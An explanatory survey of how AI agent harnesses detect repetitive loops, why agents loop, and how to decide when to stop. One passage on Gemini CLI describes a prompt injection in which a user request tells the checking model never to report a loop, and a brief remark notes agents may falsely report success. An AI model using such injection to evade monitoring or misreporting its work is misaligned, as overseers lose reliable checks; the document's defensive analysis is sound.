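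OpenRouter keeps a separate streak of identical calls for each tool. Calls to other tools don't reset the streak, but a change of input does. The detector therefore catches an agent that alternates between the same file read and the same web search. It misses an agent that alternates between reading two different files, which can continue indefinitely because each read resets the streak. OpenRouter also counts several identical calls in one reply as a single attempt, because the model requests them all before it receives the first result.

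All of these rules can fail if the input changes slightly each time. OpenRouter gives the example of a model that adds a new timestamp or random value to each call. A developer can set the detector to ignore that field, but only if they know about it.

### Repeated text

A model can also get stuck inside a single reply, writing the same phrase until it reaches its output limit. Tool-call rules don't apply here, because no call takes place. In comments on Gemini CLI's code, Google (2025) describes a detector that works on the text as it arrives:

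1. The detector cuts the text into overlapping chunks of a fixed size and computes a fingerprint for each.
2. When a fingerprint matches an earlier one, the detector compares the actual text, in case two different chunks have produced the same fingerprint.
3. It records every position where the chunk appears.
4. It reports a loop when the chunk has appeared often enough and the average distance between appearances is at most five times the chunk's length.

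The distance condition distinguishes a phrase that recurs throughout a long answer from one the model is writing over and over. The detector also ignores code blocks, because code often repeats structures for good reasons.

Exempting code doesn't cover every legitimate repetition. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user described asking a model to write an IPv6 internet address in binary. The address contains at least 80 zeros in a row. Cursor's detector treated the zeros as a loop and cut the answer off. Someone replied that this was a false positive and suggested putting the number in a code block, which worked.

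A detector for repeated text also doesn't catch repeated actions. In *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, another Cursor user reported an agent that kept requesting the same part of a file. The user claimed that a version of Cursor from August 2026 had no cut-off for identical tool calls. This is one user's diagnosis, but both reports could be true, because an agent can repeat a call without writing any text.

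### Asking another model

Exact matching misses an agent that rewords the same failed idea or tries slight variations of the same broken fix. Gemini CLI therefore also periodically sends recent turns to a language model and asks it whether the agent is stuck.

SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, reported that the first version of this check had wrongly flagged agents for large, repetitive jobs, such as adding headers to many files or changing code across a project. The checking model received only the recent turns, without the user's request, so it had no evidence that the user had asked for the same change in every file. Its instructions also didn't tell it to compare the arguments of the calls, so it could mistake editing file 12 and then file 13 for doing the same thing twice.

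SandyTao520 added the user's request to the text that the checking model reads, told the model to compare file names and line numbers, and listed batch edits as legitimate work. The change also moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and raised the default interval between checks from 3 turns to 10, so it reduces false alarms partly by checking less often. An agent that starts repeating itself at turn 5, without making exactly the same call again, can continue for 35 turns before the first check.

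Adding the user's request created a security problem. An automated reviewer warned that a request could contain instructions to the checking model, such as an order never to report a loop. SandyTao520 then put the request inside tags to separate it from the model's instructions, which makes such an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

*CANDID* combines a rule with a model and runs the rule first. The harness calls the model only when the rule finds a repeated action or pattern, and gives it the task, the current screenshot and the recent actions. The harness then intervenes if the model confirms the loop or recommends a change of strategy. This saves model calls, and the model can overrule false alarms. But the model cannot catch loops that the rule misses, so this design loses the main advantage of Gemini CLI's periodic check.

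### What happens after an alarm

The mildest response is a message to the agent. *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, a change to Gemini CLI by aishaneeshah, gives the agent one chance to recover. At the first alarm, the harness cuts off the current reply and sends the model a message describing the repetition and asking it to "take a step back". The agent then continues with one fewer turn. At a second alarm, the harness stops the agent, even if a different detector raised the alarm. The alarm count resets when the user sends a new request.

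There is a little evidence that such messages work. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that uses an open model to process genetic sequencing data. The model tended to repeat a tool call instead of finishing. A message telling it to write a summary ended the repetition in 12 of 14 cases, and in the other two the agent continued until it reached its limit on calls. The 14 cases came from only six sessions, and some of the loops might have ended without the message. The paper's controlled test used two scripted stand-ins for the model, one that always followed the message and one that never did. It therefore shows that the harness works as designed, but doesn't measure how often a real model would follow the message.

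A stricter harness blocks the repeated call. This matters most when the call changes something, but it may come too late. At a threshold of three, the airline would already have paid the $686 refund twice. A detector that compares results acts even later, because it can't compute a step's signature until the call has run. Preventing a double refund therefore requires a safeguard in the refund tool itself.

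OpenRouter warns that blocking a call may not end the run, because the model can keep repeating the blocked call forever unless the developer also sets a threshold for stopping. Once a developer switches detection on, OpenRouter by default records a repeat when the streak reaches 2, blocks the call at 3 and ends the run at 6. The developer can add another stage, in which the harness runs the next turn on a stronger model and then returns to the cheaper one. Since this costs more, OpenRouter lets the developer limit how often it can happen in a conversation.

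According to Bui, when OpenDev first detects repetition, it adds a warning to the conversation and skips the repeated call. If the agent makes the call again, OpenDev pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. (The paper's pseudocode leaves out the warning and pauses at the first detection.) Bui argues that a pause is needed because a model can ignore a warning but can't get past a harness that has stopped executing its calls. But a pause is a poor choice for an agent that runs overnight, because nobody is there to answer.

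Designers also disagree about whether an agent in a loop may declare itself finished. The *RADAgent* message pushes the model to finish, on the assumption that it has done the work but failed to stop. *CANDID* forbids the agent from ending the task while it recovers from a loop. It also blocks clicks close to the one that failed, so that the agent can't repeat the action by moving the pointer slightly. Each choice suits a different kind of loop. Forbidding the agent to finish will prolong the run if it has already changed the flight and keeps re-reading the reservation, while asking it for a summary may lead it to report success falsely if it keeps clicking a button that doesn't work.

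### Do capable models still need loop guards?

Some developers have removed guards because they think better models don't need them. An early version of koda-core used the same rule as OpenDev, three repeats in 20 calls, and limited each subagent to 20 iterations. Its developers later dropped both. In comments in the newer code, they explain that subagents should "trust the model" and cite the principle of building for the world as it will be in six months. Koda still reacts to five identical calls in a row and limits the main agent to 200 iterations, though the user can extend that limit.

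*Module loop_guard*, a page of Koda's documentation, argues against broader rules based on the number of calls or the name of the tool. Such rules would interrupt good work, because editing 12 files in one task is normal and the best models can make more than 30 calls at once. The page also argues against silently removing duplicate calls. If a model makes 66 identical calls, the user should find out and switch to another model.

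Its account of other projects is less reliable. It says that nobody else tracks fingerprints in a window, but Crush and OpenDev both do. It also says that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have no loop detection, but gives no evidence.

OpenClaw leaves its main detectors off by default and recommends them for smaller models, saying that the strongest models rarely need them. OpenHands and Gemini CLI have their detectors on by default, though SandyTao520 (2026) proposed a setting that lets Gemini CLI users turn detection off. These defaults reflect the developers' judgement, and their documentation gives thresholds but no rates of false alarms or missed loops.

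Qwen Code, a coding agent for Alibaba's Qwen models, had a rule against repeated identical tool calls, but the rule shared a switch with less reliable detectors, and that switch was off by default. *fix(core): hard-stop repeated identical tool calls* (he-yufeng, 2026) first added a separate guard to the interactive interface. A reviewer tested it with a fake model server that requested the same command in every reply. The old version ran the command 60 times and stopped only because the server did, while the version with the guard ran it nine times.

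When the reviewer ran the same test in the mode for unattended use, the command again ran 60 times, because that mode bypassed the new code. The reviewer objected that the guard protected the one mode in which a person could already press a key to stop the agent. he-yufeng then moved the guard into code that all modes share. The final version stops the agent at five identical calls in a row, even when the user has turned the other detectors off.

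Keeping the rule against consecutive identical calls and making the other guards optional is better than keeping every guard or dropping them all. The simple rule takes almost no compute, and apart from polling, few tasks need the same call five times in a row. Rules that cover long windows or rely on a model's judgement catch more loops, but they also interrupt more legitimate work. The simple rule is worth keeping even for a stronger model, because such a model may loop less often but still loop, and a single unattended loop can run for hours.

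## Why do agents repeat themselves, and does training them not to help?

A loop guard acts only after an agent has begun to repeat itself. In *DeLoop*, researchers from Google and three universities looked for the causes of repetition and then trained models to avoid it. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They ran it on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks an agent solves by calling tools.

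The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one repeated call that returned the same result as before. A run with one such call counts the same as a run with twenty, although most of the guards in use would not react to a single repeat.

### What compression removes

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its runs when it could read its full transcript. With context compression, the loop rate rose to 57.3%. Whenever the transcript passed 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and replaced the rest with a summary written by the same model. Lowering the threshold to 2,048 tokens raised the loop rate to 64.7%.

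Compression had a similar effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable model. On the 139 tasks long enough to trigger compression, its loop rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%. The researchers had to set the threshold at 1,400 tokens because Gemini's runs were otherwise too short to compress, so these rates may not apply to an agent that compresses once in a long session. Compression made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B, which looped in about 44% of runs with or without it.

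To find out why compression matters, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at 300 points after a compression and prepared two versions of its history, one with the record of the last completed call and its result and one without. They sampled the model's next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it.

The record of a call loses influence as the run goes on. For 150 points where the agent had looped, the researchers also tested the model just after the original call, and it repeated the call only 4.9% of the time. At the point of the loop, with the record still in place but further back, it repeated the call 16.5% of the time.

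This helps to explain why agents loop even when nothing is missing from their context. In 25.2% of the compressed runs, the agent repeated a call that was still in the context word for word, which is close to the 29.0% for runs with the full transcript. In another 32.1%, the agent repeated only calls that had been replaced by a summary. Even when the summary listed the calls the agent had already made, the loop rate stayed between 52.0% and 62.7%.

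*Terminal-World* (2026) describes an agent, run on a model with 32 billion parameters, that had to write a program to beat others in a programming game. The agent wrote one, ran out of context, and received a summary. It then announced a new strategy but wrote exactly the same program.

### Extra steps after a summary

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested how compressing an agent's history affects what it does next. At each of 590 points, they restored AppWorld's simulated apps to the same state and let the agent continue either from its recent history or from a summary of it. This measures the effect of compression more precisely than comparing whole runs, because the same agent behaves differently from one run to the next. With the summary, the agent's first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to be blocked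 or cause an error. The agent also repeated calls more often, most clearly from the second action onwards.

They also tested whether agents still recognised the end of a task. They took the last decision before each run ended and resampled the model's next action using different versions of the history. With the full history, the agent ended the run 66.6% of the time. With a summary of about 2,000 tokens, it did so 44.6% of the time. With the older messages cut off instead, it did so 77.2% of the time, so the summary itself seems to make it harder for the agent to recognise that the work is finished.

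Most compressions of an agent's context do little harm. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 197 compressions, continuing each run nine times from the summary and nine times from the original text. The summary lengthened the rest of the run in 151 cases, but by more than five steps in only 12. Eleven summaries cut the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Some of the harmful summaries came from runs that succeeded, so a developer who inspects only failed runs will miss them.

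### When the record makes repetition more likely

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about the record of a call. Gumaan tested six models with fewer than two billion parameters on tool calls that fail, for example because an argument is missing. Each model chose among four possible calls. On average, the models gave the failing call a probability of 0.06 before the failure appeared in the transcript, and 0.54 after the transcript included the call and its error message.

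To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. Most of the increase remained. Across two kinds of task, the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect, which suggests that small models copy recent text in their context regardless of the error message. Instructing the models not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

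The two findings are compatible. Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, so the models would rarely have chosen them unprompted but could copy them from the transcript. In the Google experiment, Qwen3-8B had chosen the call itself and was likely to choose it again unless it could see that the call was done. In another test, Gumaan let the small models make their own mistakes. Deleting a failed attempt before the retry multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the mistake. A harness should therefore keep a record that a call failed, but for small models it may be better to leave out the exact text of the call.

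### Habits from training

Some repetition comes from how a model learned. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied models that write out their reasoning and sometimes repeat the same passage until they reach their length limit. Many small models learn by imitating the text of a larger "teacher" model. One such model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, looped on 30% of its answers to competition mathematics problems, while its teacher looped on 4%.

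Pipis and colleagues explain the gap with a simple model. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The right step differs from problem to problem, and the student can't tell which of five candidates is correct. The best it can do is to give each candidate 70% / 5 = 14%. Restating the fact is easy to learn and keeps its 30%. If the student always picks the likeliest option, it restates the fact, finds itself in much the same position, and restates it again. In general, with n candidates and a probability p of the easy action, this happens whenever

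(1 − p) / n < p.

Choosing words more randomly breaks most of these text loops, though the answers remain longer than the teacher's. It did not help with tool calls. When the Google researchers made Qwen3-8B's choices more random, its loop rate on CodeGym rose from 57.3% to 63.3%.

Agents trained by imitation show a similar weakness. In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model assign one main cause to each failed run on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Repetition was the main cause of 0–7% of failures for four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the main cause of 23% of failures for their own 32-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on another model's successful runs.

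Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also encourage repetition. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games and found that their varied reasoning gave way to a fixed template, a failure they call the "Echo Trap". They didn't count repeated tool calls. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a programming agent whose test score rose from 29.7 to 33.3 during training, so a developer who looked only at the score would have kept the new version. But its average run grew from about 36 turns to 76, and the number of runs caught by a filter for bad behaviour rose from 23 to 194. The filter also catches agents that give up early, and it counts any failed run of more than 60 turns as an echo trap, so 194 is not a count of loops.

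When several agents work together, they can repeat themselves in their conversation with each other. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents with access to email, Discord and files got into exchanges that used up resources without ending. Exact matching would miss such an exchange if each message is new.

### Turning loops into training examples

The training method in *DeLoop*, which shares the paper's name, uses the agent's own loops. It works as follows:

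1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks with compression on. A program compares each call and result with the earlier ones and marks the loops.
2. For each looping action, the program searches the rest of the same run for the first action that is neither a loop nor the same call. If the agent never recovered, the program discards the example.
3. The program saves the context before the looping action, the looping action as the rejected example, and the later action as the preferred one.
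4. A standard technique called direct preference optimization adjusts the model so that, in the same context, it favours the preferred action over the rejected one.

In the server-counting task, for example, the rejected action is the repeated search, and the preferred one is the later call that marks the server as visited. Nobody has to judge whether the agent solved the task. Of the 8,000 pairs that the researchers used for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs.

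Training minimises this quantity, averaged over the pairs:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the context, y⁺ the preferred action and y⁻ the looping action. π is the probability that the model in training gives an action, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, here 0.05, sets how much a change in probability counts.

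At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and L = −log ½, or about 0.69. L falls if y⁺ gains probability relative to y⁻, which can happen even when both become less likely. In the training logs, the average log-probability of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred action fell from −44.0 to −51.1. The model therefore learned to avoid the loop much more than it learned the recovery. With these averages, the value inside σ is 0.05 × (−7.1 + 92.0) ≈ 4.2, and L drops to about 0.014.

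The preferred action still matters. When the researchers replaced it with a random action and kept everything else the same, the loop rate stayed above 36%. Training the model only to imitate the preferred actions left the loop rate at 37.7%.

### Fewer loops and much shorter runs

The researchers trained five models, each on pairs from its own runs, and tested them on CodeGym tasks not used in training. All figures below are with compression.

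| Model | Loop rate, before and after | Tasks solved, before and after | Steps per task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

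Compression had lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate by 9.0 percentage points, and training recovered 7.1 of them, or about 21 tasks in 300. Qwen3-8B solved hardly any more tasks after training, but it used a third of the steps.

Such short runs are suspicious, because an agent can also avoid loops by giving up early. The researchers express this as an inequality. If each action after compression has a probability of at least δ of being a repeat, and the agent averages at most ε repeats per task, then it can average at most ε/δ actions after compression. With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, the limit is two actions. The agent can take more only if it gets better at telling new actions from old ones.

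At 250 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, training cut the share of repeats from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the share of attempts to submit a final answer rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. A variant with a higher learning rate had the lowest loop rate, 0.7%, but it took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate dropped to 19.3%. Loop rate alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing which version to use.

The standard version did better than that. Within steps 5 to 9 of a run, the share of looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1% with training, so the improvement isn't just a result of ending runs sooner. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained model answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of its runs on those tasks, averaging 2.7 steps, while the untrained model solved the same share but averaged 13.0 steps.

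### Why blocking repeats is not the same

The researchers also tried a guard that needs no training. It refuses any call the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. Loops among the calls that ran fell to 5.7%, about as low as with training. But Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the guard. Runs were almost as long as before, and the model used slightly more tokens, because it still had to write each call before the guard could refuse it.

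The 71.3% includes repeats that could have returned something new, such as a second check on a pending refund. For those calls, this guard would return the old result. Training made the model more selective about repeating calls, and the share of repeats that returned new information rose from 29.9% to 69.8%.

Reminding the model after it got stuck barely changed the number of steps per task (14.9 against 15.0). But the guard and the training worked well together in the one test that combined them, where only 1.3% of tasks contained a loop and the agent solved 27.7% of tasks.

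### Outside CodeGym

Training also reduces looping on other kinds of task, but less completely. For most of these tests, the researchers added 4,635 pairs from other environments to the CodeGym pairs. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 web research questions, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, its loop rate fell from 55.2% to 27.6%, and its success rate rose by less than a percentage point.

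Success rates fell in two environments. On AppWorld, the loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, Qwen3-8B still looped in 83.5% of runs, and its success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. The model solved so few of these tasks that the drops may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that an agent that loops less will get more done.

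### Do loops cause failure?

Runs with loops fail more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs on CodeGym and 12% of the others. Qwen3-8B failed 85% and 68%, respectively.

These gaps don't show that the loops caused the failures, because an agent that can't work out what to do next on a hard task is more likely both to repeat itself and to fail. Pipis and colleagues found that, in written reasoning, the 1.5-billion-parameter student looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Long runs also give an agent more chances to repeat a call. Repetition isn't always more common in failed runs, either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, a 2026 paper on agents that carry out investigations, reports repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, perhaps because exploring involves going back over earlier steps.

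A better test is to remove the loops and see whether the agent succeeds more often. The duplicate-call guard did this only partly for Qwen3-8B, because the agent still spent turns proposing calls that the guard blocked. Success was 25.3% with the guard and 25.1% without it. Training removed most of those proposals too, but success was still only 25.9%. This model therefore seems to loop mainly because it doesn't know how to solve the task.

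The larger Qwen3 models solved more tasks after training, which fits the idea that they had the ability and were wasting their turns. But training also changed when they stopped and what else they tried, so we can't credit the whole gain to reduced repetition.

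## When is further work no longer worth its cost?

An agent that never repeats itself can still waste money by trying one new idea after another on a task it can't solve. A fixed limit eventually ends such a run, but it is set without regard to whether the next step is likely to help. A better rule compares the chance that more work will succeed with what that work costs.

### Stopping as a decision

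*Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a textbook on UCLA's mathematics site, covers the problem of choosing when to act, as observations arrive one at a time, to maximize expected payoff or minimize expected cost. The subject began with Abraham Wald's work on statistical tests in which the experimenter decides after each observation whether to collect another.

In *Do the Right Thing*, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald value a computation by how much it is expected to improve a decision, minus the loss caused by the time it takes. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of one chapter of the book, lists two kinds of computation that aren't worth doing: those that lose more than they gain, and those that can't change the decision. For example, if an airline's AI agent must pass every refund above $500 to staff, it shouldn't research the fare rules to decide whether to approve a $686 refund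 itself.

Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) studied programs that have a usable answer at any moment and improve it with more time. Their method for deciding when to stop accounts for errors in judging the current answer and the time it takes to judge it. Both matter a great deal for language models.

### Giving up on a task that may be impossible

Suppose an agent is trying to repair a piece of software, and there is an 80% chance that it can do so. If it can, each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success. A repair is worth $10, and each attempt costs $0.50.

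Let p be the agent's current probability that the task is solvable. The next attempt has an expected gain of p × 0.2 × $10, or $2p. This exceeds the $0.50 cost when p is above 1/4, which is the same as odds, p/(1 − p), above 1/3.

The odds start at 0.8/0.2 = 4. A solvable task produces a failed attempt 80% of the time and an impossible one always does, so by Bayes' rule each failure multiplies the odds by 0.8. After n failures they are

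4 × 0.8ⁿ.

| Failures so far | Odds that the task is solvable | Probability | Expected gain from the next attempt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 80% | $1.60 | Continue |
| 5 | 1.31 | 57% | $1.13 | Continue |
| 11 | 0.34 | 26% | $0.51 | Continue |
| 12 | 0.27 | 22% | $0.43 | Stop |

An agent that gives up after 12 failures completes the repair about 75% of the time and earns an average profit of $4.39 per task. The profit would fall to $3.53 if the agent gave up after 5 failures, and to $3.93 if it gave up after 20. If it gave up after 60, spending on impossible repairs would cancel out the whole gain.

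Small errors near the threshold hardly matter. Stopping one failure too early or too late costs less than 2 cents, but refusing to start costs the full $4.39. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), a paper on when agents should stop acquiring tools, therefore weights each wrong decision by the payoff it loses. A classifier that only maximizes accuracy would treat these errors alike.

### Why looking one attempt ahead is enough here

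The rule considers only the next attempt, which is enough here because an unprofitable attempt can't lead to profitable ones. Suppose the agent plans to continue after 12 failures. The odds of success are lower still by the last attempt in its plan, so that attempt loses money on average and the agent should drop it. The same reasoning applies to the attempt before it, and so on until none is left. If the next attempt is profitable by itself, trying once more is better than stopping now.

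The textbook's fifth chapter, *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, gives the general result. A problem is monotone if, once looking one step ahead favours stopping, it keeps doing so at every later stage, whatever happens in between. Looking one step ahead is optimal in any monotone problem with a finite number of steps. If the number of steps is unlimited, the proof needs a further condition, which this example meets because the reward can't exceed $10 and the total cost never falls.

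The run continues only if every attempt so far has failed, so a developer can calculate the stopping point before the run starts. The optimal rule here is a retry limit of 12. If a growing transcript made each attempt cost 5 cents more than the last, the limit would be 8. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) assumes that every round of revision costs the same, which suits short runs better than long ones.

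The one-step rule can fail if the steps are too small. Opening the source file costs money and repairs nothing, so an agent that looked only one tool call ahead would never begin. A step may also be valuable for what it reveals. Suppose that after 12 failures the agent can pay $0.30 for a test that shows whether a repair is possible. The test earns nothing directly, but it has a 22% chance of showing that a repair is possible. The agent could then continue until it succeeded, at an average cost of $2.50, for a net gain of $7.50. Paying for the test is therefore worth about $1.32 on average.

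*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the value of such information in a choice between continuing and passing the task to a stronger agent. At each step t before the last, the lowest expected cost is

V(t, b) = min{ γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V(t+1, b′)] }.

The agent can hand the task to a stronger agent at a cost of γ. The stronger agent succeeds with probability q, and failure brings a loss of L. Alternatively, the agent can continue at a cost of κ, update its belief b in its own success to b′, and decide again. Dynamic programming finds the best choice at each step by working backwards from the last one. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001) had already used this method to decide when a program should stop deliberating.

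### When a draft stops changing

In many tasks, the work improves gradually instead of succeeding all at once. The UCLA textbook uses the example of proofreading, where each reading costs money and so does each misprint that remains. If 10 misprints are expected, each reading has a 50% chance of catching each remaining one, a reading costs $0.50 and a missed misprint costs $2, the textbook's formula gives a stopping point of five readings. Under the textbook's assumptions, the stopping point doesn't depend on how many misprints each reading finds.

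A writing agent rarely has such figures. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a substitute, which is to stop when the drafts stop changing. One model wrote an answer, a critic commented on it, and the writer revised it, for up to six rounds. A small local model turned each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between successive drafts is

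d(t) = 1 − cos(e(t), e(t−1)),

where e(t) is the embedding of draft t, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The loop ends when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. This two-round wait, called a patience window, prevents one minor revision from ending the loop.

The full version also uses a language model to score each draft's quality, mainly on whether it is relevant and supported by the source passages. According to the paper's introduction, the loop stops only when the draft has stopped both changing and improving. In the published code, however, either condition is enough to stop the loop.

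Shrivastava proves that the loop always ends, because the number of rounds is limited, and that the distances and scores stay within fixed ranges. In an earlier version of the project, Shrivastava also claimed that the drafts must converge on one answer, but withdrew this because nothing guarantees that a model's revisions get smaller. Shrivastava now conjectures only that distances shrink on average. They did in the tests, but they shrank at every round in only about 5% of runs.

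The table shows results for 60 questions that require facts from several passages. The same kind of small Llama model wrote, criticised and scored the answers.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | – | 0.670 |
| Drafts stop changing | 3.9 | −38% | 0.666 |
| Full version with scoring | 2.4 | +129% | 0.666 |
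| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | 0.671 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | 0.700 |
| Best-scoring round, picked with hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | 0.785 |

Detecting unchanged drafts saved 38% of the tokens, but a limit of three rounds saved more at the same quality. The full version stopped sooner but used more than twice as many tokens as running six rounds, because the scoring used more tokens than it saved. Stopping after the first draft scored highest of the practical rules. These results may not apply to longer writing, since the questions had short answers that left little to revise.

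The last row suggests that a run often contains a much better draft. But some of that row's lead is probably luck, because the scores are noisy and its rule picks the highest of six.

A draft can also stop changing while it is still wrong. The distance measures only how much each draft differs from the previous one, not whether it matches the facts. If an airline's agent wrongly writes that $686 is on its way and then only rewords the sentence, the distance falls towards zero.

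### Letting an agent leave early

*Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways for an agent to end a run before its step limit. In one, the prompt tells the agent that it may output "EXIT" when it has finished or sees no way forward. In the other, the same model reviews the transcript after each step and answers yes or no on whether to end the run.

Both methods shorten runs but also end some that would have succeeded. If early exit saves s steps per task and lowers the success rate by d, it is worthwhile only when a solved task is worth less than the cost of s/d steps. The table shows this calculation for the methods' results on 134 simulated household chores, excluding the cost of the reviews.

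| Model and method | Tasks solved, before and after | Steps per task, before and after | Pays if a solved task is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, exit instruction | 76.1% → 61.2% | 19.0 → 13.8 | 35 steps |
| Llama 3.1 70B, review | 76.1% → 70.2% | 19.0 → 13.4 | 95 steps |
| Mistral 24B, exit instruction | 58.2% → 31.3% | 25.9 → 17.4 | 32 steps |
| Mistral 24B, review | 58.2% → 57.5% | 25.9 → 20.5 | Over 700 steps |

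The exit instruction cut Mistral's success rate almost in half, although Lu and colleagues describe the losses as minor. The figure of 700 steps is also unreliable, because it depends on a difference of one task.

Early exit is more useful when another agent can take over. Lu and colleagues let the Mistral agent stop early and gave its remaining steps to the Llama 70B agent. This raised the success rate by more than 10% within the same total of 40 steps. Working alone, the Llama agent solved more chores than the Mistral agent, so the handover makes sense mainly if Llama costs more to run.

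### How well do agents predict their own success?

The worked example assumes that the agent knows its chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 100 difficult software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave a second copy of each model the record of an unfinished run and asked how likely the run was to succeed. A quarter of the way through the runs, Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 87%, but it solved only 22% of the tasks.

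An agent's estimate of its chance of success is much harder to correct when it doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones than when it is always too high by the same amount. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. Kaddour and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the estimates distinguished the two. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At three quarters of the run, Claude scored 0.52, GPT-5.2-Codex 0.53 and Gemini 0.64.

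*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the opposite drift on an easier set of software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, including on tasks they went on to fail. Most of the OpenAI models tested got somewhat better at predicting the outcome as the run went on. The models, tasks and prompts all differed between the two studies, so neither drift is a general rule.

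Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of contracts that paid $1 for solving a programming task and cost $1 for failing. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so many accepted contracts they should have declined. Better instructions on how to weigh costs would therefore do little to improve these models' decisions.

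A rule for giving up has to distinguish between attempts at the same task, which is harder than telling easy tasks from hard ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small Qwen2.5 model on household chores. The model's stated confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.88 across different tasks but only 0.65 among attempts at the same task. The number of steps taken so far was a better predictor, at 0.75, and required no judgement by the model.

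In the worked example, an agent that started with a prior of 95% would continue until its 19th failure. An agent whose estimate stayed at 80% however often it failed would always value the next attempt at $1.60, so it would never stop. The calculation is also unreliable when attempts aren't independent. An agent that tries the same idea in different words has less than a 20% chance each time, and each failure is weaker evidence about whether another idea would work.

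A developer can use past runs to estimate how many tasks were solved and after how many attempts, instead of relying on the agent's confidence. Repetition is another signal that is easy to detect, and the looping runs in *DeLoop* failed more often than the others. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) describes a learned stopping method for models that write out their reasoning. The method predicts outcomes from the model's internal activity, then separately fits a stopping rule that maximises correctness minus the price of tokens. If the price changes, the developer can refit the rule without retraining the predictor.

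### Agents that track their budget

Raising a limit doesn't necessarily make an agent do more work. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a standard agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches whether its limit was 30 or 100, and its accuracy barely changed. It stopped as soon as it had a plausible answer. Agents that considered their remaining budget performed better, which the paper attributes to better choices about how to use each call. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents a planner that predicts, before an agent makes a paid tool call, whether the call will serve the agent's goal.

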